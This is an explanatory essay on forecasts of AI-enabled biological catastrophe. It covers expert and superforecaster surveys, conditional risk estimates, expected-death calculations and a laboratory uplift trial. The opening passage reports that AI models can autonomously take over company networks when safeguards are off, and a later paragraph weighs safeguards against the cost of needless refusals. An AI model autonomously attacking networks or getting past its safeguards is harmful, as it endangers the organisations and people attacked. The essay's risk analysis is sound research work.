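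But novices in the computer trial had a search engine in both conditions and did much better with the chatbot. By then, this result had already refuted the stronger claim that a chatbot is only a more polite search engine.

AI models can now take over both weakly protected and better-protected company networks by themselves, at least when nobody is defending the network and the model's safeguards are off. A programmer who decided early in 2026 that no model could do this was right about weakly protected networks until April, and probably about better-protected ones for several months longer. Safety researchers were right to worry about this, although some of those who measure it professionally underestimated how quickly it would happen.

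There is too little evidence to say how much the models of late 2026 would help someone make a biological weapon. The programmer who is sure they add nothing and the safety researcher who is sure they add a great deal are both relying on a trial of models that have since been replaced several times. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the laboratory trial with current models, several times as many participants, and a separate group of people with laboratory experience. METR's author thinks finding people who can run such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money.

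## Specialists' forecasts of catastrophic misuse

A trial can measure how far a volunteer gets through a laboratory task with a chatbot's help, but not how many people will try to start an epidemic, how many of them the police will stop, or how far the disease will spread. Researchers ask specialists to estimate these because there is no record of past attacks to calculate them from. The nuclear power industry does the same for accidents that are too rare to estimate from past records.

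### How researchers collect forecasts

Most biologists have little practice estimating the probability of rare events, so asking them "how likely is it?" tends to get poor answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more careful procedure that uses the IDEA protocol. For each question, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Considering the extremes should make the expert less overconfident. The experts also do calibration exercises, which show them how often their ranges contain the right answer, and experienced forecasters question their reasoning.

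A forecasting question has to state exactly which events would count. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2007, so whether the experts were right depends on how large an attack had to be to count.

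Researchers also ask conditional questions. An expert first estimates the chance of an epidemic in a given year, then estimates it again assuming AI has gained some ability. The difference between the two estimates is how much the expert thinks the ability would add to the risk.

### From 0.3% to 1.5%

The largest study of this kind on chatbots and biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. More than half had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute also put the same questions to 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, often called superforecasters.

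These are some of the experts' median answers:

| Assumption about AI | Risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The institute reports similar results for the generalists. Both groups thought precautions could remove most of the added risk.

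The 0.4% figure depends on several precautions being in place together. AI companies would have to make their models resist jailbreaks, and firms that sell synthetic DNA would have to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The leading models would also have to be closed. The figure therefore doesn't show how much refusals alone reduce the risk, and it isn't reassuring for anyone who expects attackers to use an open-weight model.

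The experts put the risk a quarter of a percentage point higher if AI matched virologists on a written test than if it enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, even though the second sounds far more dangerous. They may have assumed that an AI that could match virologists would have other worrying abilities too, or the difference may just be noise.

Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already reached that level by April 2025.

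### At least 1,200 expected deaths

If the experts' medians are right, an AI as good as the best team of virologists raises the yearly risk by 1.2 percentage points. Multiplying this by the smallest epidemic that counts gives

(0.015 − 0.003) × 100,000 = 1,200

extra expected deaths a year. This is a minimum because the epidemic could kill many more than 100,000 people. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes a similar point about cyberattacks, where rare disasters can account for much of the expected harm. As an invented example, suppose nine out of ten such epidemics would kill 100,000 people and the tenth would kill 10 million. The average toll would then be 1.09 million, and the extra expected deaths would rise from 1,200 to about 13,000 a year.

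Righetti reached a similar figure using a different model, of attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus like influenza and helped attackers plan, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti counted any epidemic that killed over 10,000 people, but assumed a typical one could kill millions.

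Suppose a programmer and a safety researcher both accept the 1.5% forecast. The programmer is right to say that there will almost certainly be no such epidemic next year, because the chance of avoiding one is 98.5%. The safety researcher thinks a danger that adds 1,200 or more expected deaths a year deserves heavy precaution, and may well be right too. They could argue for a long time without noticing that they agree about the facts. They might notice sooner if they considered a decade, over which a constant 1.5% annual risk gives a 14% chance of at least one such epidemic.

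Whether the precautions are worthwhile also depends on their cost. Righetti values 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion, so 1,200 deaths a year would come to about $10 billion. Suppose safeguards prevented half of those deaths, a benefit of $5 billion, but 500 million users lost time to needless refusals. If each user lost 15 minutes a year and valued their time at $20 an hour, the cost would be $2.5 billion and the safeguards would be worthwhile. If each lost an hour, the cost would be $10 billion and they wouldn't be. Someone could therefore accept the specialists' forecast and still think a particular chatbot refuses too much.

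### Why the median is a shaky input

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey in which the institute put a similar question to 77 forecasters. The median was again 0.3%, but the forecasters disagreed widely. A quarter gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, those two answers imply 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

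The median can also be the wrong average for this calculation. If five forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is about 2.3%. If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, expected deaths depend on the mean, which is over seven times as high. But almost 90% of the mean comes from one forecaster, who may have misread the question. The 1.2-point rise is also a difference between two medians, which may come from different experts, so the typical expert's own two answers could differ by more or less than 1.2 points.

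Individual forecasters are very unsure as well. Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths in the scenario with more capable AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, and some of their ranges for the same quantity didn't overlap. Their uncertainty grew with each real-world assumption, from about a factor of ten for the number of people able to make a virus to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. The reviewers' medians were close to Righetti's, but reading a draft with Righetti's figures beforehand probably pulled them closer.

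Estimates also vary widely between panels. The AI risk experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, though the definition of catastrophe included large financial losses.

Finally, forecasts of human-caused epidemics cover more than misuse. In the later survey, at least, the institute counted accidental laboratory leaks as well as deliberate attacks, so some of the 0.3% would remain even if nobody misused a chatbot.

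### Checking forecasts against the laboratory trial

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2028, but the trial that gave novices eight weeks in a laboratory allowed researchers to check a related one. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Chatbot and internet |
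|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups of forecasters. Overall, the forecasters expected chatbots to raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points, but the chatbot group did slightly worse than the comparison group.

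The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, but even they overestimated the chatbot group's. If that group's true success rate had been 16%, there would have been less than a 1% chance of seeing only four successes among 77 people.

The virologists, by contrast, mainly overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory even without a chatbot. People who have used a technique for years may forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists' median forecasts imply that a chatbot would make novices 1.3 times as likely to succeed, while the superforecasters' imply that it would make them twice as likely. The trial was too small to rule out either ratio.

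It is also hard to be sure that superforecasters are better at this in general. Parry and colleagues tested for differences between groups and found none that were statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled their data, the three groups came out in the same order over 75% of the time. That is suggestive, but there is still a fair chance that the order would differ in another sample.

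Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts became noticeably less spread out. This may show that evidence can reduce disagreement, but participants also saw one another's forecasts, and some may have moved towards the middle for that reason.

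The forecasters thought there were obstacles to an outbreak besides a lack of laboratory skill. When they considered a hypothetical new trial in which 25% of chatbot users succeeded, compared with 5% of other participants, their median forecast of an outbreak rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

This survey also gives a reason to doubt the 1.5% in the 2025 study. By the time the survey took place, o3 had already matched the virologists. If forecasters had reacted as the earlier experts said they would, the survey's median should have been near 1.5%, but it was still 0.3%. The panels were different, and some respondents may not have heard about o3. Still, people asked to imagine an AI as good as top virologists may picture a more dangerous world than the one they later find themselves in. Their conditional forecasts could then overstate how much the ability itself adds to the risk.

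### The 2022 tournament

Specialists and generalists had disagreed much more in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its participants made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then revised their answers. They included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom only 14 specialised in biological risk. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives the medians:

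| Forecast | Superforecasters | Biological risk specialists |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Number of biological attacks killing at least 1,000 by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Number of biological attacks killing at least 100,000 by 2050 | 0.19 | 0 |

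The generalists usually gave lower figures than the specialists, and the gap was widest for extinction, where the figures differed by a factor of 100. But the generalists gave a higher figure for large biological attacks, the question closest to catastrophic misuse. The specialists' answers are hard to reconcile. They expected no attack that would kill 100,000 people by 2050, but gave a one-in-ten chance that an engineered pathogen would kill many millions by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates with particular causes, or may have been thinking of a cause the questions left out. They may also have expected the danger to come from accidents or after 2050.

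According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), about one in ten superforecasters gave a probability at least as high as the median specialist's 10.25% when answering the same question.

The specialists were probably not typical of their field. The institute had recruited some through organisations that work on existential risk, and it told a reader of Williams' post that they were probably more concerned than, for example, people at a global health security conference. The 2025 study recruited more widely, from leading biology laboratories as well as think tanks, and found little difference between experts and generalists. Selection could explain much of the change, although the 2025 question also concerned a smaller disaster and a nearer date. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT launched, so its participants weren't judging chatbots.

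### Whom to trust

A virologist knows which steps need practice, and a biosecurity specialist knows which DNA suppliers check their orders. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single hard step blocks every attack, and described several imperfect layers of defence, like slices of Swiss cheese. A generalist who doesn't know about these layers could easily treat one breakthrough as decisive or miss its importance.

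Generalists have a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects, and they have less reason than specialists to think one particular hazard is the important one. They are also used to starting from how often similar events have happened. But most of their successful forecasts were of events no more than a year or two away, and large biological attacks have almost no history to start from. The tournament's teams disagreed even about whether to count failed and suspected attacks.

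On the 38 tournament questions resolved so far, experts working within their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters did worse on AI, giving a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with 8.6% for the experts. Accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks, so identifying the best forecasters doesn't show whether those more or less worried about these risks are right.

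Individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and always predicting no catastrophe is accurate until one occurs.

Few people know both AI and the hazard well. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that meaningful estimates required such people, and doubted that generalists could fully replace them on highly technical questions. AI models may be another substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July. In September, a group of four leading models forecast a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, compared with 2% from the institute's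 panel of experts. The individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and nobody can score them on that question for decades.

Combining forecasts is safer than relying on one group's. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Researchers could also divide the work by asking virologists how often novices fail at each step and terrorism specialists how many people would try. They could then ask generalists whether the combined result is plausible. Williams suggests adding questions that can be answered sooner, such as how many DNA companies will screen their orders voluntarily. Forecasters would then build a track record on the causes of an epidemic before one happens.
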